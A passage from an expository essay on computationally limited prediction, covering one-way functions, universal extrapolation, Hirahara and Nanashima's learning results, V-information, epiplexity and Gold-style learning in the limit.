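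The postulate does not require the penalty to be exactly 1/*t*. Weights of $2^{-|p|}/t^2$ also satisfy it, and they would favour program B over program A by a factor of 262,144 instead of 16. The 1/*t* penalty makes sense for dividing up search time, because $2^{|p|} \cdot t$ is roughly the work that Levin search needs to reach a program's answer, but it is less clear why the same penalty should apply to nature.

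The penalty can also be seen as an allowance for a forecaster's limited time. The two interpretations sometimes lead to different conclusions. Suppose a colleague has already run program A and published its next thousand bits. If the penalty only reflects the time it takes to run A, it should disappear, and A regains its lead of 1,024 to 1. But if the penalty is there because slow sources are rare, it should stay.

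A forecaster who treats the penalty as a concession to limited computing power doesn't need the postulate. The regret bound holds on every sequence, though it is too weak to be useful when all the programs that print the data are very slow. But the speed priors suit this purpose poorly, because computing them may take exponential time or longer. Vovk's limits suit it better, because a forecaster can set them to match her own computer, provided she accepts that she has no guarantee for sources outside them.

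## Can universal prediction be done efficiently?

Vovk's predictor is efficient because it ignores sources with long programs. These include any source that contains a long secret, such as a random key. Cryptographers design processes so that no fast algorithm can recover the secret from the output, and efficient universal prediction is possible only if all such designs fail.

### Stretching a secret seed

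A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. For example, multiplying two large primes takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover two 1,000-bit primes from their product in a reasonable time. Formally, some polynomial-time algorithm computes the function, but every randomised polynomial-time algorithm, given the output for a random *n*-bit input, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. A chance is negligible if, for every constant *c*, it stays below $1/n^c$ once *n* is large enough.

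A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that any efficient test accepts with only negligibly different probability from a random string of the same length. Such a generator is a one-way function, since anyone who could recover seeds could recognise its outputs. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved the harder converse, that any one-way function yields a generator. The output can be as long as any fixed power of the seed's length. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) note in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that private-key encryption is also possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

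Suppose a generator stretches a uniformly random 256-bit seed into a million bits. A Bayesian mixture over all $2^{256}$ seeds gives each one weight $2^{-256}$, so its total log loss is at most 256 bits, whichever seed was used. Typically, each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After a few hundred bits, only one seed is left, and the mixture predicts the rest with certainty.

An algorithm can compute this mixture exactly by running the generator on every seed. But there are about $10^{77}$ seeds, and a computer that tried $10^{18}$ of them per second would need more than $10^{51}$ years.

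A predictor fast enough to use loses nearly one bit per symbol if the generator is secure, because anyone could turn a better predictor into a test:

1. Run the predictor on a string of a million bits and add up its log loss.
2. Accept the string if the total is below 999,960 bits.
3. The probabilities that the predictor gives to all million-bit strings sum to at most 1, so fewer than $2^{999{,}960}$ strings can pass. That is less than one string in $2^{40}$, so coin flips pass less than once in a trillion trials.
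4. If the generator is secure against tests this fast, its outputs pass almost as rarely. The predictor therefore almost always loses at least 999,960 bits.

Putnam's construction needed a different sequence for each predictor, but here a single source defeats every efficient predictor for almost every seed. This result applies to predictors chosen before the coin tosses that determine the seed. Someone who already knew the seed could write a fast predictor that contains it and incurs no loss.

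With the seed length fixed at 256, the claim needs the concrete assumption that no attack using a realistic number of steps breaks this generator. A polynomial time limit would not rule out trying all $2^{256}$ seeds, because that number is a constant. The asymptotic form therefore lets the seed grow. If the seed has *k* bits and the output has $k^3$, the mixture loses at most *k* bits, and every polynomial-time predictor loses at least $k^3 - k$ bits except with negligible probability. As *k* grows, the loss per bit tends to 0 for the mixture and to 1 for the polynomial-time predictor.

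The asymptotic form assumes only that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and P = NP would mean that an algorithm could also solve each of them in polynomial time. Finding a seed that fits the data is an NP problem, so no generator would be secure if P = NP.

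### Cryptography or extrapolation

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) connected this failure to Solomonoff's theory in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random*. They considered universal extrapolation, which means predicting the continuation of any sequence produced by an unknown efficient random process, and concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

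The seed example also has a stronger form. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function, which a secret seed selects from a large family. An observer who can ask for the function's value at any inputs she chooses still cannot efficiently distinguish the answers from coin flips, so choosing her own experiments doesn't help her predict the value at a new input.

For the other direction, let $M_T(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints a string beginning with *x* within *T* steps. This is a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior. By the same dominance argument, its regret is at most about *d* bits relative to any efficient source that *d* bits describe, if *T* is large enough. The problem is to calculate $M_T$ without running the machine on all $2^T$ possible inputs. Impagliazzo and Levin's method estimates it by sampling:

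1. Suppose that one input in $2^{20}$ makes the machine print a string beginning with *x*, so $M_T(x) = 2^{-20}$.
2. Use a random hash function to turn each *j*-bit string into a *T*-bit input, which gives a sample of $2^j$ inputs. With *j* = 10, the chance that the sample contains a suitable input is at most about one in a thousand. With *j* = 23, the expected number of suitable inputs is eight.
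3. The smallest *j* for which the sample contains a suitable input is therefore probably close to 20. For at least two thirds of the hash functions, it differs from $-\log_2 M_T(x)$ by at most 3.
4. Finding a suitable input in the sample amounts to inverting an easily computed function. If no one-way functions exist, a fast algorithm can do this for typical outputs.

A more careful version brings the estimate within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and the ratio of two such estimates gives the probability of the next bit. The exact statement requires one algorithm to work for every unknown distribution that some program can sample in *T* steps, but allows it to fail on a small fraction of the strings drawn from that distribution.

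Impagliazzo and Levin add that inverting a function might be easy for some input lengths and hard for others. Extrapolation would then be possible at the easy lengths and cryptography at the hard ones. They also consider limiting the machine's memory instead of its time. An algorithm with about *S* bits of memory can compute the version of *M* restricted to *S* bits, but it may need $2^S$ steps.

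### Learning in a world without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin left the proofs to a later paper and did not define universal extrapolation exactly. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied a definition and proofs in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some NP problems are hard on average but no one-way functions exist. It seemed the worst of all worlds because it would have neither fast general methods for NP problems nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima propose the alternative name "Learnabilica", because many kinds of learning would be easy there.

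Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages, changing their internal states as they go. Eve sees only the messages and tries to impersonate Bob by generating his next message with the right probabilities. Naor and Rothblum showed in 2006 that Eve can succeed if there are no one-way functions, but their method required her to know the programs that Alice and Bob run. Hirahara and Nanashima's method works without this knowledge. If the secret initial state has *s* bits, Eve needs to see on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages for her forecast of the next message to be within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution with probability $1-\delta$. Ignoring constant factors, that is a million messages for a 1,000-bit secret with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1. The earlier method's bound was $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$, which gives a billion.

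The new bound follows from dominance. The relative entropies between the true forecasts and those of the time-limited prior sum to at most about *s*, so their average over *m* messages is at most about *s*/*m*. If *m* is $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, this bound on the average is $\varepsilon^2\delta$, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of the messages can have a relative entropy above $\varepsilon^2$. For the remaining messages, a standard inequality implies that the total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

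The guarantee holds "on average" in a sense that involves two random steps. An unknown efficient process first draws the secret, which determines the source, and the source then generates the data. The learner must succeed for most secrets the process would draw, but it may fail on particular ones.

Hirahara and Nanashima measure how bad an exception can be by its computational depth, which is

$$-\log_2 M_t(x) - K(x),$$

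where *K(x)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* and $M_t(x)$ now counts only outputs that equal *x* exactly. Random strings are shallow because no program compresses them, whatever its running time. A string of 0s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A deep string has a short program, but only one that takes very long to run. The learner's running time is polynomial in $2^D$, where *D* is the depth of the secret, so a secret with a depth of 100 bits is hopeless. But an efficient process rarely produces deep strings. Beyond a threshold that grows with the logarithm of *t*, every further ten bits of depth make the string about a thousand times less likely.

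The same framework covers agnostic learning, in which a learner sees labelled examples and tries to label new ones almost as accurately as the best possible rule. Extrapolation alone, which draws a single guess from the forecast, is not accurate enough, so the learner draws many guesses and takes the majority. For example, if a label is 1 with probability 2/3, a single guess drawn from the correct forecast is right only 5/9 of the time, whereas always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time. The learner needs about $s/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

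Several learning tasks are possible on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist. They include agnostic learning and a task that looks much easier, doing slightly better than chance when the learner can choose which examples to see.

It is still unknown whether Pessiland is possible. In 2026 Hirahara and Nanashima expressed the question as a gap between two approximation factors for one learning problem, estimating the length of the shortest program that fits most of the examples. Estimating this length within a factor of $\ell^{1-o(1)}$, where $\ell$ is a parameter of the process that generates the examples, is hard on average exactly when NP is, while estimating it within a factor that is a constant multiple of $\ell$ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Closing the gap would rule out Pessiland.

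### A time-bounded counterpart of Solomonoff's theorem

In 1964 Solomonoff had already suggested limiting the running time of the programs in his method. The relevant quantity is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. Levin's *Kt* instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. An algorithm can compute $K^t$ by running every short program for *t* steps, but this takes exponential time.

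Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that a fast way to approximate this quantity would make efficient prediction possible for every efficient source, including those with deep secrets. Their assumption is that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm returns, with high probability, an estimate $\tilde K(x,t)$ such that

$$K(x) \le \tilde K(x,t) \le K^t(x) + O(\log(t|x|))$$

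for every string *x* and every sufficiently large *t*. The estimate need not be close to $K^t(x)$, since it may fall as low as the unlimited complexity *K(x)*, and the gap between the two can be about as large as the length of *x*.

Even this weak assumption is false if cryptography is secure. If the generator's program is short, a million bits of its output have a time-bounded complexity of at most a few thousand bits, because the program and the seed reproduce them quickly. Almost every random string of that length has a complexity close to a million bits, even with no time limit. The estimate would therefore be small for the generator's output and large for coin flips, so it would tell them apart, which should be infeasible if the generator is secure.

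The theorems concern a randomised program with an *s*-bit description that prints at least *m* strings of *n* bits each within *t* steps. The predictor is given *n*, *s* and *t*, but not the program. In each round, it receives the earlier strings and outputs a guess at the next one. The round succeeds if the distribution of the guess is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the next string's true distribution given the earlier ones. For every such program and every sufficiently large *m*, a randomly chosen round must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table gives the number of rounds required, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and an example with *s* = 1,000, *n* = 1 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$.

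| Predictor | Running time | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not know *m* | polynomial in *t* | $s\,n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ | $10^{14}$ |
| knows *m* | $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | $10^6$ |
| any predictor at all | unlimited | at least $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ | $1.1 \times 10^5$ |

The first two rows depend on the assumption about $K^t$, but the third does not. Part of the lower bound comes from an adversary like Putnam's that stores *s*/2 bits in the program, each chosen to be the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The predictor therefore fails in *s*/2 rounds, and these failures can make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of all rounds.

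### Deriving the assumption from easy NP problems

The assumption about $K^t$ holds if NP is easy on average in a strict sense. This means that for every NP problem and every efficient way of generating instances, some randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves most instances. On the rest it may answer "don't know", but it may give a wrong answer only with small probability over its coin tosses. As far as anyone knows, this hypothesis is weaker than P = NP.

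Whether a string has a short program that prints it within *t* steps is an NP question, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. The derivation relies on earlier work by Hirahara and runs roughly as follows:

1. Most random strings have no short program, so the algorithm answers "incompressible" for most of them. It never gives that answer for a compressible string, so it serves as a test of compressibility.
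2. To estimate the complexity of a particular string *x*, choose *k* random sets of positions in *x* and record whether each set contains an odd or even number of 1s. Put the list of sets and the *k* results together in one long string.
3. Suppose a 300-bit program prints *x* quickly and *k* is 400. The long string is then compressible, because the program and the list of sets are enough to reproduce all 400 results. The test detects this.
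4. Conversely, if the test can distinguish the results from coin flips, a reconstruction procedure uses the test to describe *x* in only slightly more than *k* bits.
5. The value of *k* at which the test begins to succeed is therefore a good estimate of the complexity of *x*.

The ban on wrong answers matters in the third step because an algorithm that was wrong about a tiny fraction of strings might be wrong about the ones built from *x*. Hirahara and Nanashima explained in 2023 that if the algorithms for NP could make such errors, even the average-case easiness of NP was not known to give efficient learning for every secret. The newer theorem avoids this obstacle by using the stricter hypothesis.

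Hirahara and Nanashima show that if NP problems are easy, about $(s/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ samples are enough to build an efficient imitation of a source whose outputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Before this result, nobody knew whether easy NP problems would allow efficient learning even of such sources.

### Using the past as advice

A fast algorithm for sampling from the time-limited prior's predictions would predict every efficient source well, because the prior dominates each of them. A crude method is to run random programs until one reproduces all the data so far, then use that program's next output as the prediction. After *n* bits of data, this may take about $2^n$ attempts.

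Hirahara and Nanashima divide the data into blocks. Every program may read the completed blocks as "advice", so it only has to reproduce the unfinished block, which they call the "context". If the context has 20 bits, a random program reproduces it at least about once in a million attempts, up to a constant factor, no matter how much advice there is.

But a fast program may be unable to make use of the advice. The first few hundred bits from the generator typically determine its seed, yet a fast program that reads them has almost no chance of printing the next long block. The assumption about $K^t$ rules out such cases by way of a chain rule. Let $q^t(x \mid z)$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program with access to *z* prints *x* within *t* steps. Then for any blocks $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ that make up *x*,

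$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} q^{\,\mathrm{poly}(t)}(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}) \le q^t(x) + m \cdot O(\log t).$$

Describing the blocks one at a time, each with the help of its predecessors, takes only slightly more bits than describing all the data at once. Without time limits, Kolmogorov complexity always satisfies a rule of this kind. With time limits, a secure generator violates the rule, because all its output together has a short description while each new block still needs a long one. Older proof techniques gave an error term proportional to $m^2$, which would be too large to give a useful result when there are many blocks. The new proof reduces it to a multiple of *m* by computing an estimate of each block's description length along the way.

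For longer blocks, the predictor replaces trial and error with the 2023 method, whose running time is exponential in computational depth. The chain rule limits the average depth of a block given its predecessors, so a fraction $1-\delta$ of the blocks have depth $O((\log t)/\delta)$. This gives the running time of $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ in the second row of the table.

To avoid the exponent $1/\delta$, the other predictor uses several different divisions of the data. At first, at least three quarters of the blocks are easy to predict. The predictor merges neighbouring easy blocks, which roughly halves the number of blocks, and repeats the process on the new division. After ten rounds, only about one original block in a thousand has never been part of an easy block. Since there is no way to tell in advance which division will suit the next block, the predictor mixes the forecasts from all ten,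 which adds at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits per block. It also can't compute depth, so it classifies a block as easy if its own forecasts describe the block in about as few bits as the estimates from the chain rule.

### A predictor that needs no assumption

The abstract of the paper's first version, *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (July 2025), described only conditional results. The revision adds a theorem that holds whether or not cryptography is secure, and that identifies which sources an efficient algorithm can predict instead of assuming something that would make all sources predictable.

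The criterion is prequential compression, which divides the *N* bits printed by a source into blocks of a fixed length and describes each block with the help of the blocks before it. Each block is again measured by $q^t$ given the earlier blocks, with a time limit *t* that is a fixed power of their total length. The source is compressible to within $\varepsilon$ if the expected sum of these values is at most its entropy plus $\varepsilon N$. Entropy is the expected loss of someone who knows the source's probabilities, so no description can do better on average.

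Hirahara and Nanashima proved that these two conditions are equivalent for any family of sources, one for each *N*:

- For every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, some fixed block length and some fixed power make the source compressible to within $\varepsilon$ for all large *N*.
- For every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, some randomised polynomial-time algorithm gives forecasts of the next bit that are within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over a random position and random data, for all large *N*.

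They also describe a fixed list of polynomial-time algorithms, one for each $\varepsilon$ and each power *c* in the time limit. If any efficient algorithm meets the second condition, algorithms on this list meet it too. The algorithms sample random programs in the crude way, which takes polynomial time because the context never exceeds one block of fixed length.

Someone still has to choose *c*, much as Vovk's forecaster has to choose her limits. The constants are also very large. For an accuracy of 0.1, the block length used in the proof would be about 400 million bits, and the number of attempts allowed for matching a context is exponential in that length. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the method may be too slow to be practical. Their equivalence covers only constant accuracy and one bit at a time, and they leave open whether it extends to longer strings.

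### Simple sources that remain out of reach

If one-way functions exist, some sources with short descriptions can't be learned in practice. One example is a pseudorandom generator. Its program and seed take up a few thousand bits at most, so *M* loses no more than that on a million bits of output. A speed prior would also predict the output well, but it takes too long to compute. A reasoner with limited time loses nearly a million bits, and she can't fix this by collecting more data or choosing a better prior beforehand.

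None of this shows that natural sources are unlearnable. Universal extrapolation has to work for every efficient source, so a single family of exceptions makes it impossible. The known exceptions, such as encrypted messages, are designed to be unpredictable. The theorems give no reason to think that the weather or English text hides a secret in the same way. There is some evidence against this, since Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that deep learning models compress their training data well in the prequential sense, even after accounting for the models' many parameters.

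A source can also be partly predictable. Suppose every second bit is 0 and the bits in between come from a secure generator. No efficient predictor comes close to the true probabilities of the generator's bits, so this source fails both of the equivalent conditions and the guarantee for the fixed list doesn't apply. But a restricted mixture's regret bound still holds relative to every predictor it contains. If one of them predicts the 0s and gives each of the other bits a probability of one half, the mixture's loss is about half a million bits on a million bits of data, and no efficient predictor could do noticeably better.

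## Does a computationally limited observer receive the same information?

An observer with unlimited time can learn to predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but one with limited time can do little better than guess. Both observers receive the same amount of information by the standard measures.

### Two theorems that ignore computation

Claude Shannon's theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information. Suppose someone who knows all the relevant probabilities predicts *W*, first without any data and then after seeing *X*. The mutual information *I(X;W)* is the average number of bits by which seeing *X* lowers her log loss. The data processing inequality states that if *Y* is the result of processing *X*, with or without extra random bits, then

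$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

This holds because anyone who has *X* can do the processing herself and then make every prediction that someone with *Y* could make. In this argument, the processing can take any amount of time.

Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule. For any computable function *f*,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where *K(f)* is the length of the shortest program for *f* and *c* is a constant. A program for *x* followed by a program for *f* is enough to print *f(x)*. If the two have 1,000 and 200 bits, then *f(x)* has a complexity of little more than 1,200 bits, even if the calculation takes a trillion years.

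The mutual information of two strings is $K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$, and *Algorithmic Statistics* proves that no deterministic algorithm can increase it by more than a constant. Levin stated laws of this kind for infinite sequences in 1974 without proofs. According to Vereshchagin (2019), his *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* contains the first published proof of the law for random processing.

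### Information that nobody can use yet

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The public key and the encrypted text together determine the original message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text. Yet a reader can easily tell the topic from the plain text and has almost no chance with the encrypted text until it is decrypted, even though decryption adds no information by Shannon's measure.

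Puzzles and games are similar. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that fit into a few hundred bytes and ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters. By the inequality for *K*, the trained network contains little more information than the rules, the training program and any random numbers it used. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that *K* misses what AlphaZero learned, because a player with limited time would much rather have the network than the rules.

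### How random does it look?

Cryptographers were the first to define information relative to an observer's abilities. In 1982 Andrew Yao measured entropy by how far an efficient algorithm can compress the data, provided that another efficient algorithm can restore it. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby instead defined a pseudoentropy based on indistinguishability. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) states that a random variable has at least *k* bits of this pseudoentropy if it is computationally indistinguishable from some variable with a min-entropy of at least *k*. Min-entropy is the negative logarithm of the most likely value's probability. A million bits from a secure pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed have a min-entropy of at most 256 bits but a pseudoentropy of a million bits.

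Cryptographers can use pseudoentropy almost as if it were real entropy. An extractor turns partly random data into nearly uniform bits. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) explains that an extractor applied to data with high pseudoentropy produces bits that look random to any efficient test. This helps in studying keys that have partly leaked.

The definitions do not always give the same value. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports a proven separation between Yao's measure and pseudoentropy. It also describes a third version, in which the high-entropy variable can differ from test to test. Even with a fixed time limit, the entropy of the data depends on what the observer is trying to do with them.

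### Two observers, one set of data

Xu and colleagues' measure, predictive V-information, applies to any restriction on the observer. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of predictors she can use. Her uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the expected log loss of the best predictor in $\mathcal V$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbf E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that *f* assigns to the actual outcome given *X*. The same formula without *X* gives the observer's initial uncertainty, and the V-information from *X* to *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers it. The definition also requires that she be able to ignore *X* and still make any forecast she could have made with it. Otherwise, seeing data could make her predictions worse on average.

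Suppose an alarm sounds only when two switches are both on, and each switch is independently on half the time. Clara's predictors can look at only one switch, while David's can look at both. Before looking, both give the alarm a probability of 1/4, for an expected loss of 0.81 bits. If Clara's switch is off, she knows the alarm is silent, and if it is on, she gives the alarm a probability of 1/2.

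| Observer and data | Loss without data | Loss with data | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, original readings | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| David, original readings | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Clara, after a technician combines the readings | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

In the last row, a technician has replaced the first reading with a 1 if both switches are on and a 0 otherwise. Clara now gets 0.81 bits from the one reading she can look at, so processing has increased her information. Shannon's mutual information is 0.81 bits in every row. If the alarm sounded when exactly one switch was on, Clara would get no information from the original readings and David would get one bit.

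The inequality fails for Clara only because she can't combine the readings herself. If her family of predictors had included every one that first combines the readings and then applies one of her existing rules, the technician could not have helped her, for the same reason as in Shannon's proof. A data processing inequality therefore still holds for V-information if the observer could have done the processing within her limits.

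V-information also depends on direction. With a one-way function, an efficient observer can predict the output from the input but not the reverse, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same both ways. A limited observer can also receive more information than an unlimited one. If someone gives her the 256-bit seed of a secure pseudorandom generator, her uncertainty about a million bits of output falls from nearly a million bits to zero. An unlimited observer starts with at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the same output, so she can gain at most 256 bits.

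Restricting the predictors makes the measure easier to estimate. Shannon's mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for V-information that shrink as the sample grows, provided the family of predictors isn't too rich. If the predictors are linear, with suitable limits on the size of the weights and the data, a million samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 bits with 90% probability. For linear predictors, V-information is a version of $R^2$ from regression, the share of the variance that the data explain.

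### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

Noise scores highest on the measures of computational entropy, although there is nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues therefore split the description of the data into two parts. For a time limit *T*, they consider all the programs *P* that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within *T* steps, and select the one with the shortest total description:

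$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{\,|P| + \mathbf E[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}.$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, and the program's expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure structure, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure whatever still looks random. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because a very short program gives every string the same probability. For an efficient observer, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed also has almost no epiplexity.

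More computing time can raise or lower epiplexity. Suppose someone wants to predict the later state of a simulated system from its starting state and has three programs available.

| Program | Length | Expected loss | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses uniformly | 50 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,050 bits | fast |
| uses a catalogue of common patterns | 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 7,000 bits | slower |
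| simulates every step | 300 bits | 0 bits | 300 bits | very slow |

As the time limit grows, the epiplexity rises from 50 bits to 2,000 and then falls to 300. An observer who doesn't have enough time to run the simulation has to learn the catalogue, although the rules that generated the data are much shorter.

### What the experiments found

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Their quick estimate is the total by which the loss during training exceeds the final loss. It is high if a network keeps improving for a long time, and low if it learns immediately or not at all. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network's training with examples drawn from the first. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets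 in the same order.

One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, so both measures were low. They made no progress on rule 30, and nearly everything counted as random. They improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take equally long to run.

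With 64 updates of rule 54, epiplexity rose with the computing budget and then dropped abruptly. Beyond a certain budget, the best networks wrote out 16 successive states, four updates apart, instead of predicting the final state directly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to simulate the rule.

Predicting data can also take more skill than producing them. In another experiment, the networks received the starting state of 32 cells, with up to five hidden, and had to predict the state after four updates of rule 30. Their loss eventually fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible, but the computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity also grew. To predict well, a network had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the answer it had already received, which the program generating the data did not have to do.

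The order of the data also matters, although total Shannon entropy is the same in any order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave both higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of networks did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. These results are only modest evidence that epiplexity predicts what a network can transfer to new tasks.

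Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random. For larger data sets, they derive a formula from published measurements of how loss falls as networks and data grow. With their constants, a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, and 2.7 trillion bits of apparent randomness. A trillion pixels from 32-by-32 images contain only about 5 billion bits of structure. This figure rises to about 14 billion if learned symbols replace the pixels as tokens, so it depends partly on how the images are encoded.

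### How much depends on the chosen observer?

All these measures require someone to specify the observer. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), usable information depends on the biases and expressiveness of the predictive model as well as on the data. Clara's 0.31 bits therefore depend on Clara as much as on the switches. This dependence is fine if the model family describes a real observer, but less so if someone chose the family for convenience and then reports the result as a property of the data.

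Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time it takes to find one, so the best predictor in the family may be one that no realistic amount of training would reach. I think their own formal definition has the same problem, and their proof that epiplexity can grow without limit shows why. The data in that proof are pairs of an input and the value of a pseudorandom function with a fixed secret key. A program that contains the key describes the data better than any very short program, so the best program cannot be very short. But an efficient learner could not discover a typical key from the data, so epiplexity can include structure that such a learner could not extract. Their experiments mostly avoid this problem because they count training time. The proof also guarantees only logarithmic growth, far less than the estimates for text.

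The split between structure and randomness can also be unstable. Suppose a 300-bit program and a 5,000-bit program both give a total description length of about 10,000 bits. Switching to a universal machine that adds two bits to the longer program could change the epiplexity from 5,000 bits to 300, even though the invariance theorem keeps the total nearly fixed.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a risk model that learns about market crises from simulated prices. If developers also give the model the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to that task.

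### Does information theory need replacing?

Finzi and colleagues present their results as answers to "apparent paradoxes" in information theory, but none of the results contradicts a classical theorem. The measure defined by Xu and colleagues equals Shannon's mutual information when the family contains every possible predictor, and the proofs about epiplexity use Shannon's entropy throughout. The data processing inequality concerns an observer with unlimited computation, who could have done the processing unaided, so it doesn't rule out that processing helps a limited observer learn. The dispute is over which quantity describes learning, and the answer may differ between a cryptographer and someone choosing training data.

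The classical quantities still set limits that no amount of computing can overcome. A one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text is independent of the message, so its V-information about the message is zero for every family of predictors. Even an observer with unlimited time, who could break RSA, would learn nothing about the message from the encrypted text.

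The same limit applies to synthetic data. A program fitted to the records of 100 patients can generate a million more records, and a doctor may find it easier to spot a pattern in them. But the new records can't show whether a drug works in children if the original records and the program's assumptions leave that open.

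## Does requiring a computable learner change what can be learned in other theories?

Putnam aimed his argument at Carnap's inductive logic, but the conflict it exposes does not depend on probabilities or program length. In several other theories of learning, a computable learner can also do less than an ideal one. How much less depends on what counts as success, and often on whether the learner must give an answer for every possible set of data.

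### Settling on the right program

Formal learning theory grew out of work by Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. It studies which methods reach a given goal on a given problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. If she conjectures that they are, and changes her mind only when she sees a raven of another colour, she will end up with the right answer, though she may never know that it is right. If she refuses to go beyond the evidence and all ravens are black, she never answers the question.

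In 1967 Gold applied this kind of standard to sequences. A learner sees more and more of a computable sequence and keeps naming a program that might have produced it. The learner identifies the sequence in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program computes the sequence.

A single learner can identify every computable sequence if it doesn't have to be computable itself. Like the scientist in Putnam's preferred method, it goes through a list, here of all the programs that print forever, and always names the first one that fits the data. No algorithm can print this list, but that alone doesn't show that a computable learner must fail, since it might use some other method.

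No computable learner can identify every computable sequence, whatever method it uses. A learner that did could also predict every computable sequence, by running the program it currently names and copying the next bit. It might hang a few times on wrong programs, but from some point on it would always be right. Putnam's diagonal program can't rule out such a learner, because the program would hang whenever the learner did. *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot, 2024) surveys later work on learners that can hang, including a 1974 result by Karlis Podnieks that shows none of them can predict every computable sequence. Given the bits printed so far, an adversarial program tries the learner on every possible continuation, in parallel, until it finds one after which the learner makes a prediction. It prints that continuation and then the opposite of the predicted bit. The search always succeeds, because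 by assumption the learner can learn the sequence that continues with 0s forever. The program repeats this procedure forever, so the learner makes infinitely many errors on a computable sequence.

### Learners that sometimes fail to answer

Learners that must make a prediction after every finite string are much weaker than learners that may run forever on some strings. Jānis Bārzdiņš showed in 1972 that the weaker kind can learn a family of sequences exactly when some list of computable sequences includes the whole family and a single program can calculate any bit of any sequence on the list. By a theorem of Lenore and Manuel Blum, this condition is roughly equivalent to having one computable time limit that covers every member of the family.

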